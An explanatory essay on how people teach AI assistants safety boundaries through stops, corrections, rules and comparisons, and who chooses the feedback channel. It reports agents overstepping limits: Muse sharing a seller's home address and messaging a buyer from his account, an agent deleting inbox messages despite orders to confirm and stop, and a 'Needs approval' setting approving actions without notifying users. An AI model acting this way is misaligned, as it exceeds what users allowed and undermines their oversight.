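# Letting people choose how they teach machines their safety boundaries

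## What is a safety boundary, and who chooses how it is taught?

A safety boundary is the line a person draws between what a machine may do and what it must not do. People can teach a machine this boundary by stopping it, correcting it, labelling examples, comparing its behaviours, writing rules or explaining in ordinary words what they want. Engineers have usually decided in advance which of these methods a person can use. Letting the person choose instead might help the machine learn a more accurate and complete boundary and give people better grounds for trusting it, but few studies have tested this directly.

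Ruth, an invented user, has connected an AI assistant to her email, her bank account and her private messages. It answers routine mail, pays bills and arranges appointments. Ruth is happy for it to pay the electricity company, but she would be unhappy if it paid a stranger's invoice because the invoice looked official, or told a client why she spent Tuesday in hospital. Her boundary lies somewhere between these cases. She has never written it down, and she would probably discover parts of it only when she saw the assistant cross it.

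Assistants like Ruth's are already on the market. Meta launched one, Muse, on 8 September 2026. *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* (Paul, 2026) reports that Muse can send emails, sell a car and book travel on a person's behalf. Later that month Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse struck a deal, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse sent him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing of this at the time, according to *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026).

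This looks like overreach, which is an action by an AI agent that goes beyond its task, but it may not have been. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that Robb's screenshots could not settle whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on one that Robb had already given. A Meta employee told Robb that in similar reports the company had looked into, Muse had followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Selling a keyboard for pickup also requires giving someone an address eventually, so it is hard to tell whether sharing it went beyond the task. After the visit, Robb taught Muse a boundary in words by telling it to check with him before agreeing to any more pickups.

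### The channels

A feedback channel is a kind of input through which a person teaches a machine. Ruth might have any of these:

- She stops the assistant while it is acting.
- She corrects it, for instance by rewriting a draft email before it goes out.
- She demonstrates, handling a week of mail herself while the assistant keeps a record.
- She labels or rates single actions as acceptable or unacceptable.
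- She compares two possible actions and picks the better one.
- She describes a feature that matters, such as any mention of her health.
- She approves or refuses each action as it comes up.
- She writes a rule, such as "never pay a new recipient without asking me".
- She gives an instruction in ordinary words, as Robb did.

These categories overlap. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates demonstrations from corrections partly by length, since a demonstration typically covers a whole episode and a correction only a few steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that some researchers treat a correction as another demonstration. Ordinary language is the most flexible kind of input, because Ruth can use it to comment on one comma or on her whole attitude to money.

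When Ruth refuses a payment, she settles only that payment, but she can also write a standing rule before the assistant acts, and the software will apply it to every later case it covers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) built such rules around four consequences that people without a software background can recognise: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each, the user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never". These categories fit Ruth's assistant well. They could be harder to apply in Robb's case, because giving a buyer an address both sends a message and discloses private information.

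Teaching a boundary is also different from enforcing it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop, even though she had stated her wishes clearly through two channels. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, distinguishes between how a user specifies a policy, how the system derives an internal version of it, and how that version is enforced. The choice of channel can also affect enforcement. Ordinary software can check a rule written in a fixed format and block an action even if the model tries to take it, whereas a sentence typed into a chat may depend entirely on the model's compliance.

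### Who picks the channel

Often the designer fixes the channel before Ruth opens the app. When Michael and Roesner tried ChatGPT's chat mode in May and June 2026, it required explicit approval for every action that fell under a permission policy, and they found no way to switch this off or to approve anything in advance. A user could answer yes or no to each request but could not choose to write a rule instead. Other products, such as Muse, combine parts the designer fixed with parts people choose. Muse requires approval before it sends mail or completes a purchase, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, and a second program called Sentinel asks the person for permission when it judges that necessary. But people also choose which apps to connect, as Paul reported, and they can type instructions.

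An algorithm can instead pick the channel during teaching. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) presents software for experiments with different kinds of human feedback. It lists as one advantage of having several kinds available that the agent can select whichever would help its learning most. Ruth's assistant might show her two replies to a client and ask which is better, then ask her to label a batch of payments once comparisons are no longer informative.

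Ruth may instead choose the teaching method herself. She might do so once, when she sets the assistant up, or case by case, correcting an email today and writing a rule about payments tomorrow. Among the systems Michael and Roesner surveyed, AC4A gives users a small choice of how to teach, because they can define permissions either in natural language or by selecting from fixed options. OpenAI's Codex comes close to offering such a choice. Its users can let a language model approve actions for them, for all the tools in a session at once, but this only lets them choose whether to be asked, not how to teach.

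The word "system-chosen" covers both the designer's choice and the algorithm's. Ruth's own choice can easily outperform a clumsy channel that a designer imposed on everybody, but outperforming an algorithm that selects each question for its expected information is much harder. Results from one comparison therefore do not carry over to the other.

Choosing the channel is also different from drawing the boundary. Five of the systems in Michael and Roesner's survey ask the user for no specification and predict her permissions from context, so the system draws the boundary and Ruth has no channel. In other cases, Ruth may write every rule herself, but in a format the designer forced on her. Her authorship matters because people differ. In Michael and Roesner's example, a product-wide policy that lets passport details go only to recognised airlines suits neither the traveller who uses a specialist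 booking service nor the one who never wants her passport shared. But a study of user-written rules tests authorship, and gives only indirect evidence about whether Ruth should have been free to teach in some other way.

Letting Ruth choose how she teaches the assistant should improve her feedback. Metz and colleagues note that the quality of feedback may depend on factors such as the person's knowledge, her personality and the effort the task demands of her. Ruth knows more about these than any designer does. She knows, for example, that she is bad at writing rules but quick to spot a bad email. Her choice of channel may also be evidence about what she wants, an idea called meta-choice. If she presses the stop button when she could have made a milder correction, the assistant can infer that something was badly wrong.

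The argument against letting Ruth choose is equally simple. She does not know what the assistant has already learned, so she cannot tell which input would teach it most, and she may just pick whichever channel is least trouble. Both arguments are plausible before looking at any evidence. As recently as 2023, Metz and colleagues wrote that there had been little systematic investigation of learning from a larger set of feedback types. Comparing who picks the type is harder than comparing the types themselves.

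### Three research traditions

Work on the question comes from research communities that do not always read each other's work. End-user programming studies how people without training write programs, such as spreadsheet formulas, mail filters and "if this happens, do that" rules for the lights at home. It contributes the written rule as a channel, along with long experience of people writing rules that don't do what they meant. Some recent proposals, including six of the systems in Michael and Roesner's survey, let users write plain sentences. This spares users from learning a formal notation but leaves software to interpret what they wrote.

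In interactive machine learning, a person teaches a system through repeated feedback. She sees what the system currently does, gives it a small piece of information, looks at the result and repeats the process. Marking messages as spam is an everyday example. Ruth does not need to be able to state her boundary, only to recognise a violation when she sees one. The weakness is that she gives feedback only on what she happens to see.

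Participatory design has a more political origin, in Scandinavian workplaces of the 1970s, where trade unions wanted a say in the computer systems that would reorganise their members' jobs. Its principle is that those affected should help to design the system. Applied to Ruth, it raises an awkward point about choice. She may pick freely from a menu of four channels, but somebody else wrote the menu. (Her client, whose messages the assistant also reads, has picked nothing at all. Boundaries that bind several people bring further problems.)

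### What would count as a better boundary

Accuracy is how well the learned boundary agrees with the person's own judgements of test cases. A boundary that is accurate for Ruth can therefore still permit things that her bank or her sister would object to.

Suppose Ruth reviews 100 actions that the assistant might take and finds 35 unacceptable. A filter trained on her feedback then blocks 30 of the 100, including 24 that she found unacceptable. Precision is the share of blocked actions that she finds unacceptable, which is 24 out of 30, or 80%. Recall is the share of unacceptable actions that the filter blocks, which is 24 out of 35, or 69%. The filter correctly blocks 24 actions and correctly allows 59, so it classifies 83% of the 100 actions correctly.

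Another filter might block only 8 of the 100 actions, all of them unacceptable. Its precision is 100%, but it misses 27 of the 35 actions Ruth wanted to prevent. Because it also lets through all 65 acceptable actions, it still judges 73 cases correctly, only ten fewer than the first filter. A filter that blocked nothing would score 65%, or 99% if only one action in a hundred were unacceptable, which may be closer to an ordinary week of email. A study that reports only the share of actions judged correctly therefore gives little information about safety. The two kinds of error also have very different consequences, since wrongly blocking a payment makes a bill late, while wrongly permitting a message can lead to a stranger turning up at the door.

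Completeness is how far a boundary covers every kind of unacceptable case, including kinds the person did not think of while teaching. Recall can hide a gap in completeness. Suppose Ruth's 35 unacceptable actions were 15 payments, 12 messages and 8 disclosures of private information, and the first filter caught 14 of the payments, 10 of the messages and none of the disclosures. Recall would still be 69%, even though the filter missed every disclosure, the kind of action that caused Robb's trouble. If the 100 test actions had included no disclosures, nobody would have noticed the gap.

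Trust is the third outcome, and more of it is better only if the boundary works well enough to warrant it. Ruth may come to trust her assistant because she enjoyed choosing how to teach it, but her enjoyment is not evidence that the boundary works. Michael and Roesner found that a setting in the Claude chatbot could mislead people in a similar way. Under the setting, called "Needs approval", Claude sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without notifying the user. A person who had picked that setting would have believed that she was making the decision. To measure warranted trust, researchers need to record both how far people rely on the boundary and how often it fails.

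### Whether people want a say

Some people set the boundary by withholding access altogether. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert quoted in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, would love an AI agent's help but does not trust any commercial agent with his email, banking details or health records. Withholding access is very safe, but it prevents the agent from doing most of what it is for.

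*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, January 2026) found that some people want finer control over a chatbot. In the study, 22 adults chatted for about a month with "Day", a companion chatbot that the researchers had built, averaging roughly nine sessions and 168 messages each. They did not know that Day was following one of two conversational strategies, either digging persistently into a topic or getting "bored" and switching to another. They also did not know that it kept a psychological profile of each of them, with goals for the next conversation. After the researchers disclosed all this in a closing interview, 12 of the 22 wanted constraints they could control themselves, such as being able to tell Day to "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired".

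The timing probably raised the number, since participants had just learned that the chatbot was steering them, which gave them a reason to want a way to stop it. The interviewers had also been asking which conversational mode they would choose in future. The participants were young, 24 on average, and were found through snowball sampling, in which participants recruit others. Day could pester them but could not spend their money. Presumably people want control at least as much when an assistant can empty their account, but the study did not test this.

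What participants wished for is more informative than how many wished for it. Day could not reliably observe when a person was tired, so a rule written in advance would help only if she also reported each day how she felt. Participants were asking for a boundary they could adjust as they went along. None of them got to set such a constraint during the study or choose between ways of setting one. Their answers are evidence that people want a say in the boundary, but don't show whether they also want a say in how the machine learns it.

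## What does each kind of feedback tell a machine?

When Ruth stops her assistant, edits its draft or writes it a rule, the software has to work out what she would want in cases she has not mentioned. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one way to do this for every kind of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice among several options, and assume that the one Ruth took was probably one of the better ones by her own standards. Later studies that mix several kinds of feedback have built on this model.

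### Feedback as a choice

To use the model, a designer first has to list the options Ruth had. Sometimes they are on the screen, as when she compares two draft replies, but often the designer has to guess them. The designer then maps each option to something the assistant might do, a step that Jeon and colleagues call grounding. For example, pressing the stop button becomes "everything the assistant did up to that moment, followed by nothing", and leaving it alone becomes "whatever the assistant was about to do". Each of these behaviours has a reward, a number for how much Ruth values it. The assistant tries to infer these rewards from her choices.

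The probability that she takes a given option is:

P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all her options

The exponential makes better options more likely, and β (beta) sets by how much. Ruth chooses at random if β is 0 and almost always takes the best option if β is very large. When two options differ in reward by 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1 and 95% of the time if β is 3. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. The formula also adds the fewest further assumptions about a person if all we know is how far her choices fall short of the best on average.

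Suppose Ruth stops the assistant as it opens her private messages. Before she does, the assistant thinks it equally likely that reading the messages is unacceptable to her, and worth −2, or acceptable, and worth +1. Stopping is worth 0, and β is 1. If reading is unacceptable, the probability that she presses stop is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. If reading is acceptable, the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(1)), or 0.27, since people sometimes stop things by mistake. The assistant's belief that reading is unacceptable therefore rises from 50% to 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.27), or 77%. A second stop in the same situation would raise it to 91%.

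If Ruth had watched and done nothing, the same calculation would have lowered the belief to 14%. This inference is risky because doing nothing is a choice only if she knew she could have stopped the assistant. Matt Robb did not know that Muse was writing to his buyer, so his silence did not show approval. Jeon and colleagues point out that a designer who guesses the hidden options wrongly may get worse inferences.

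The example also leaves out most of what the assistant needs to know. Ruth may object only to the assistant reading messages from her doctor. If it was opening those messages, the stop is as consistent with that objection as with a general ban, and further stops at the same point would not show which is right. The assistant also needs a rule for turning rewards into a boundary. Here the boundary is a reward of 0, so an action is unacceptable if Ruth would rather the assistant did nothing.

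### What Ruth can express through each channel

A stop is evidence that one course of action was worse than doing nothing. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) gets more information from a stop by treating it as a choice of when to stop. If Ruth lets the assistant open her inbox and stops it only at the folder of hospital letters, opening the inbox was presumably fine. This assumes she could see what the assistant planned to do next. A stop doesn't show what she wanted instead or what she minded about the action.

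When Ruth corrects a draft, her options are all the edits she could have made. Jeon and colleagues' main example of a correction is a person pushing a robot arm. The software bends the planned path to fit the push, keeping its two ends in place, and infers that the person prefers this path to the ones other pushes would have produced. A simpler version assumes only that the corrected behaviour is better than the original. Either way, if Ruth deletes a sentence about the hospital and fixes a comma, the assistant cannot tell that only one of these changes concerned a boundary. Corrections also keep the task fixed. When Jeon and colleagues compared the channels in a small simulated room with a rug, a correction taught the robot nothing about its goal, because every corrected path still ended there. Similarly, Ruth cannot show by editing an email that the assistant should never have written to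 this client.

In a comparison, Ruth chooses between two behaviours, and the formula uses only the difference between their rewards. If two replies are worth 1 and 3 to her, and β is 1, she picks the better one with probability 0.88. If they are worth −5 and −3, the probability is still 0.88. An assistant that learned only from such comparisons could therefore rank every possible action correctly without learning where in that ranking actions become acceptable. Offering "do nothing" as one of the two options would solve this, though the comparison would then work much like a stop button.

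A demonstration is a choice from everything Ruth could have done, so it can carry much more information than a comparison. In the simulated room, one comparison ruled out the possibility that the person liked the robot to cross the rug. One demonstration ruled that out too, along with the possibilities that the person liked a dirty rug or disliked reaching the goal. But a demonstration shows a boundary only through what the person doesn't do. Ruth may have paid no strangers last week because she never would, or because no stranger sent her an invoice.

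Ruth can label an action as good or bad, but her label may depend on what she expected from the machine. Jeon and colleagues interpret a punishment as a preference for what the person had expected, citing research showing that people reward and punish a machine according to how well it does relative to their expectations. If the assistant usually writes excellent emails, Ruth may give a thumbs-down to one that is merely adequate. Asking her explicitly whether the action was acceptable should reduce this problem, but each label still covers a single action and does not show which of its features mattered.

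The closest thing to a rule in Jeon and colleagues' model is a "proxy reward", a scoring formula that a designer writes with certain situations in mind. The machine treats her choice of that formula over others she might have written as evidence of what she wants, but does not assume that the formula holds everywhere. In one case study, a designer set weights for a robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. Her weights worked in both training situations, but many other weightings fitted those situations equally well, and some of them produced bad paths in new ones. One improved path and one comparison then eliminated every weighting that failed in any of the four situations.

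Ruth's rule "never pay a new recipient without asking me" has the same weakness, because she can't write a rule for something she hasn't thought of. The rule covers the stranger's invoice, but if a fraudster persuades the assistant to change the electricity company's bank details, the recipient is not new. Software that enforces the rule literally would let the payment through, while an assistant that treated the rule as evidence might ask her first.

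The model treats an instruction from Ruth as a choice from all the sentences she might have said, and it maps each sentence to the behaviours that fit it. Literal readings can go badly wrong. A robot that never moves complies perfectly with "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. The model captures this reasoning by comparing what a person said with what they could have said. Ruth can express almost anything in words, but the assistant still has to know which actions fit them. For example, if she tells it to keep her health private, it has to determine whether it may tell a client that she has an appointment on Tuesday.

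She can also use several channels together. The model then multiplies the probabilities of her choices, assuming they are independent once her wishes are fixed.

### How reliable people are in each channel

The 77% in the worked example depended on a β of 1. With a β of 3, the same stop would have raised the assistant's belief to 95%. If Ruth pressed the button by accident, an assistant that overrated her reliability would be much more confident in its mistake.

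Earlier systems typically used the same β for every kind of feedback, and often set it to 1. Ghosal and colleagues argued that β should differ between kinds, since showing a machine what to do can be much harder than choosing between two options. They tested this in a simulated grid of coloured squares, where the machine had to infer how much a person valued each colour. In a calibration phase, they first gave the simulated person known values and estimated β for each kind of feedback from how closely her feedback matched those values.

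When the simulated person made many errors, using the estimated β worked much better than assuming a β of 1. Overestimating β did far more damage than underestimating it. When a person makes a poor choice, the probability of that choice under her true wishes falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so the machine comes to reject those wishes. If she never makes mistakes, her true wishes remain among the best explanations of her feedback whatever β the machine assumes. A designer who is unsure should therefore choose a low value.

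People also err in systematic ways. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, people who fixated on the most intense moment of an experience, and people who were too optimistic or pessimistic. When a simulated person had both of the first two biases, a machine that learned from their demonstrations and assumed a β of 1 lost about 37% of the possible improvement over random behaviour. With an estimated β it lost 11%, and with a perfect model of the biases it lost 5%. Estimating β did not help when the simulated person was too optimistic.

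The most informative kind of feedback also depended on how reliable the person was. Demonstrations were most informative when she was very reliable, and comparisons were when she was not. An unreliable demonstrator can do many things that reveal little about her wishes, whereas a well-chosen comparison gives her only two options, both informative.

The researchers then ran a study with seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five sets of values. They deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by using slippery controls. Estimating β improved what the machine learned from demonstrations and did no harm with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped especially when the machine could choose between the two channels. The study is a good reason not to assume the same β everywhere, but it does not show which channels people are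 generally good at, because a different interface could have reversed the result. Calibrating β also depended on telling people what to want. A product could have Ruth practise on an invented person's inbox, but she might be more or less careful with her own.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared more kinds of feedback but involved no human participants. The researchers' software generated six kinds from a known reward: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. A description gave a value to a whole group of similar situations, as if Ruth had said that emails mentioning her health are bad. The ten simulated tasks included walking, swimming, moving an object with a robot arm and driving on a highway. For each kind of feedback, the researchers trained a model of the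 reward on 10,000 examples, then trained an agent to maximise the reward that model predicted.

Comparisons are a standard way of collecting human feedback at scale, but other kinds of feedback matched or beat them across the tasks. The two kinds of description usually did best, though demonstrations did best in the swimming task. Descriptions also still worked well when the researchers added errors.

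I would not conclude from this that Ruth should describe features instead of labelling emails.

The software formed each group automatically and gave it the average true reward of its members, whereas Ruth would have to notice the group herself and judge it as a whole. The researchers also added errors on a similar scale to every kind of feedback, although people probably make more errors with some kinds than with others. None of the six kinds of feedback was a stop or a rule.

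Using more kinds of feedback may not produce a better boundary. Averaging the models from all six kinds did as well as the best single kind in one task, but no better than the average single kind in another. A learned reward that closely matched the true one also did not reliably produce a better agent, and in one walking task agents came close to expert performance with learned rewards that matched the true one poorly.

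### Penalties and hard constraints

The methods so far turn Ruth's wishes into rewards, which an assistant can add up and trade against each other. Suppose revealing her hospital visit carries a penalty of 2 and winning back an annoyed client earns a reward of 3. The total is positive, so an assistant that maximises reward will reveal the visit. Even with a penalty of 10, it would do so if winning back the client earned more than 10. A hard constraint instead removes the disclosure from the assistant's options before it compares rewards.

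*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that designers should start from constraints whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. Under a fixed penalty, a language model that should give no unsafe responses may still give a few if they make it slightly more helpful. Penalties also make it easier to weaken a requirement unnoticed, because lowering a penalty looks like routine tuning, while relaxing a stated limit is a visible change.

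Sometimes no penalty gives the right answer. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues adapt from earlier work, x lies between 0 and 90 degrees, and the aim is to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the best permitted answer is 30 degrees. If a penalty replaces the limit, the aim becomes to minimise cos x + c × sin x. When c is less than 1, the answer is 90 degrees, where sin x is twice the limit. When c is more than 1, the answer is 0 degrees, which is within the limit but makes cos x as large as it can be. No value of c gives 30 degrees. For Ruth, the equivalent would be an assistant that either ignored her boundary or avoided everything remotely near it, however carefully the designer adjusted the penalty.

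Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit soft preferences better, and that a constraint satisfied in training can fail on new data. Ruth would prefer the assistant not to send emails after ten at night, but she would forgive one that saved a contract. She would not forgive the assistant for sharing her medical records. A stop looks the same in both cases, but a rule containing the word "never" makes the difference explicit.

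### Learning constraints from demonstrations

Machines can also infer hard constraints from what people avoid, usually by looking for behaviour that would have earned more reward but that the person never chose. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) describes software that alternates between two steps. It trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible within its current guess at the constraint, then revises the constraint to penalise whatever best distinguishes the agent's behaviour from the person's. If clients keep asking Ruth why she missed a meeting, forwarding the hospital letter would settle the matter fastest. She writes a vague apology every time, so the assistant can infer that something rules out forwarding the letter.

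This works only if the assistant knows what Ruth was trying to achieve. If it wrongly believes that she values speed above everything, it may conclude from her long, polite replies that short ones are forbidden. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes two assumptions of earlier work as restrictive, that the reward is fully known and that the demonstrators are all of one type. Its method infers the constraints that everybody shares and learns each person's preferences separately. This could be a problem for personal boundaries, because if Ruth were the only person who refused to forward medical letters, the method would presumably treat her refusal as a preference, which other considerations can outweigh.

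Learning from preferences has the same difficulty. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), an established approach collects separate preference labels for task performance and safety, but realistic preferences mix several aims. When Ruth prefers one email to another, she may be thinking about both tone and privacy.

Qadri and colleagues also found that these methods learn a broader constraint than the one the person had in mind. A driver who avoids hitting trees also avoids every combination of position and speed from which a crash would be inevitable, so her safe driving doesn't show which of the situations she avoids are crashes and which only lead to them. The researchers proved that, under idealised conditions, the software learns to avoid both. In simulations with about 200 navigation tasks, the learned constraint roughly matched this larger set for both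 an agile and a less agile vehicle. A constraint learned from the less agile vehicle would make the agile one needlessly cautious. Ruth's assistant could become too cautious in a similar way. She may never open suspicious attachments because a virus would ruin her old laptop, while the assistant could open them safely on an isolated machine.

Some methods can learn a constraint only by breaking it or seeing others break it. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations. Its software learns how the system responds near the demonstrated behaviour, generates small variations that would have earned more reward, and treats these as probably forbidden. In simulated robot tasks, it recovered constraints better than existing methods that learn from fixed data. With this method, an assistant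 would not have to send a disastrous email to learn that it shouldn't. But the method assumes that the demonstrator was close to optimal, which amounts to assuming a high β. If Ruth never thought of a better way to do something, the assistant could wrongly conclude that she had forbidden the better way.

### Learning constraints from stops

A stop marks an objectionable situation directly, so the software does not need information about the person's goals. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) used stops to teach a warning system for drones. In one experiment, a single member of the research team watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. The software recorded the situation at each stop and gave a warning whenever a later flight came close enough to one of those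 situations.

To set what counts as close enough, the software measures the distance from each recorded stop to the nearest other stop. With 25 stops and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the basic version of the method uses the 24th smallest distance as its warning radius. If later flights resemble the ones the person watched, the software will on average miss at most 10% of the flights she would have stopped.

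This guarantees recall but sets no limit on false alarms. To guarantee a miss rate of 1%, the method needs at least 99 stops, so Ruth would have to catch her assistant misbehaving at least 99 times. The method has no equivalent of β and treats every stop as correct. Someone who stops flights early will teach it a more cautious boundary, and people with different standards may need separate boundaries.

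The guarantee also fails for kinds of danger that the person never saw. Feldman and colleagues tested this in a simulated room with obstacles on both sides. When the teaching data included flights from only one side, the system missed more collisions as flights from the other side became more common. When a quarter of the teaching data came from the other side, the miss rate stayed close to the 5% target.

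They also tried using the learned region to make a drone safer. Without any changes, the drone crashed in 52% of flights. The researchers used a very large penalty to approximate treating the region as off limits, which reduced the crash rate to 32%. A milder penalty reduced it to 30%. The stricter version did no better because both penalties led the drone to take routes that had not come up during teaching. On these routes it often hit the corners of obstacles, where the learned boundary had gaps. Steering back towards a known safe flight whenever a warning appeared reduced the crash rate to 14%.

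## What changes when the machine or the person picks the kind of feedback?

The drone software learned from stops alone, so nobody had to choose a kind of feedback. Once a machine can interpret several kinds, either the machine or the person has to decide which comes next. The machine can ask for the kind it expects to learn most from. If the person decides, the machine may also be able to learn from her choice. Jeon and colleagues derived both possibilities from their model, which treats feedback as a choice among options, and tested them only on simulated people.

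### How a machine picks

An assistant can't know in advance what Ruth will answer, but it can calculate how much each possible answer would change its beliefs. Jeon and colleagues propose that it should ask through the channel with the largest expected information gain:

information gain = the average of log₂( P(answer, given what she wants) ÷ P(answer) )

P(answer) is how likely the assistant thinks the answer is before it knows what she wants. The average covers everything she might want and every answer she might give, weighted by how likely the assistant thinks each combination is. If an answer is equally likely whatever she wants, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the assistant learns nothing from it. This version measures gains in bits, and completely settling an even choice between two possibilities gains 1 bit.

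Suppose the assistant assigns equal probability to two possibilities: reading Ruth's private messages is worth −2 to her, or it is worth +1. It could show her two replies about a late delivery and ask which is better, but her answer wouldn't depend on how she feels about her messages, so it would give 0 bits about that. It could start opening the messages while she watches with a stop button. With a β of 1, she would press stop 88% of the time if she minded and 27% of the time if she didn't, so her response would give 0.30 bits. Or it could ask her to label the action as acceptable or unacceptable. If she labels more carefully than she presses buttons, with a β of 3, the label would give 0.85 bits, the most of the three, so the assistant should ask for it.

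Jeon and colleagues note that a designer can easily add penalties for things like the person's time. If labelling took Ruth three times as much effort as watching, it would yield 0.28 bits per unit of effort, and the stop button would yield slightly more. A designer would also want to count the harm a question can do. An assistant that opens private messages to see whether Ruth objects may commit the violation it is trying to learn about, and the basic formula doesn't include that harm.

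The ranking of channels also depends on β. If Ruth labels no more carefully than she presses buttons, the label provides the same 0.30 bits as the stop, and the assistant has given her extra work without learning more. A robot that overestimates how reliable a person's demonstrations are will likewise ask for them when comparisons would have taught it more, as Ghosal and colleagues illustrate. The formula also covers only one question ahead, so an assistant using it can miss a question that would become useful in combination with the next.

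### Machines that choose among channels

Jeon and colleagues simulated learners in eight small grid worlds, four for teaching and four for testing, where the reward depended on the colour of each square. One learner could ask only for demonstrations, another only for comparisons, and a third could choose between them. Each had ten rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 different true rewards. The software kept a set of possible rewards rather than using the formula itself. It struck out rewards that an answer contradicted and picked the question expected to leave the smallest set. This method assumes that people never make mistakes.

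Demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards fastest in the early rounds, then levelled off. Comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed them further. The learner that used both ended up with a more accurate reward than demonstrations alone could give, in fewer rounds than comparisons alone needed. This makes sense because a demonstration rules out many rewards at first, but adds nothing once all the remaining ones predict the same path. A comparison can still help then, by showing two paths that those rewards rank differently. However, the set-up favoured demonstrations, because the software judged them by how much uncertainty they would leave on average and comparisons by how much they would leave in the worst case.

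*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) let an algorithm choose among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and good-or-bad ratings. It was tested on four simulated problems, including landing a spacecraft and arranging pizza toppings, with a simulated teacher that answered 20 questions without error. The algorithm usually selected one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. In a problem where demonstrations were unavailable, it selected 14 to 18 corrections first. On average across the problems, it learned better than learners limited to one kind of feedback, and better than a learner with a fixed order of three demonstrations followed by comparisons. Its advantage was clearest when every question had to use the same starting position, so that a second demonstration would have largely repeated the first.

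This is evidence that an algorithm can choose the kind of feedback better than a designer who fixes it in advance. It is weaker evidence about safety boundaries, because the simulated teacher called a behaviour good if it beat roughly three quarters of the alternatives. That is a high standard of performance, but it has little to do with whether the behaviour was acceptable.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also tried weighting the channels by effort, with 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a rating. The algorithm then selected ratings more often. These weights were examples, not measurements of anyone's effort. The algorithm divided the information gain by the logarithm of the weight, so a demonstration, with four times the weight of a rating, needed to be only 1.9 times as informative to be selected. Designers therefore determine much of what the algorithm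 selects when they choose the weights and the formula.

Choosing among channels does not always help. In *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, a thesis that includes the INQUIRE work, Callaghan (2023) then simulated learners and teachers that each represented preferences in one of three ways, which gave nine pairings. In eight of the nine pairings, learners that used only demonstrations did at least as well on the pizza task as learners that chose among all four channels. When the learner and teacher both used the simplest representation, these two kinds of learner each scored 0.999 for similarity to the teacher's ideal pizza, against 0.665 for learners that used only comparisons, 0.432 for only corrections and 0.186 for only ratings.

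Demonstrations look very good when the teacher is flawless and never gets tired, but Callaghan warns against building robots that ask only for demonstrations, since effort and frustration matter too. Callaghan also points out in the thesis that people's mistakes differ between kinds of feedback. A clumsy demonstration may still be good enough to learn from, while a mistaken rating tells the machine the opposite of what the person meant.

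Eleven people then taught both the pizza and landing tasks, answering ten questions in each session through channels the software picked. The study compared two ways of representing preferences, and the software picked the channels for both, so the study can't show whether letting it pick helped. In the landing task, one of the learners started mostly with corrections, moved on to comparisons and got worse as teaching continued. Callaghan suggests that people's answers to the comparisons may have been hard to learn from. But the software could also only choose from 2,200 precomputed landings, and simulated teachers did worse with this limited set too.

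*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) comes closest to teaching a safety boundary. Its robot first treats all its actions as harmless, then learns which ones have bad side effects. For example, breaking a vase on a carpet counts as a mild side effect and breaking one on a hard floor as a severe one. The robot looks for situations where its predictions have been wrong, then picks a question format based on how informative it has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to respond in it. The robot also gives extra weight to formats it has rarely tried.

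In four simulated tasks, this method did about as well as the alternatives or better. Two of those alternatives resemble crude versions of letting the user choose. One always used the format that took the person the least effort, and the other used the one she was most likely to provide. So if Ruth would just pick the easiest format, an algorithm might serve her better. But these two alternatives could not adapt their choice to the situation as Ruth could, and the researchers assumed that every answer would be immediate and accurate.

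The best order also varied between tasks. Demonstrations worked better before corrections when the robot was pushing a box, but after them in the vase task. When the robot used only one format, corrections did best, though they required constant supervision. Rankings did worse because, when both actions in a pair were safe, the software still marked the one the person had not picked as unacceptable.

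### Leaving the choice to the person

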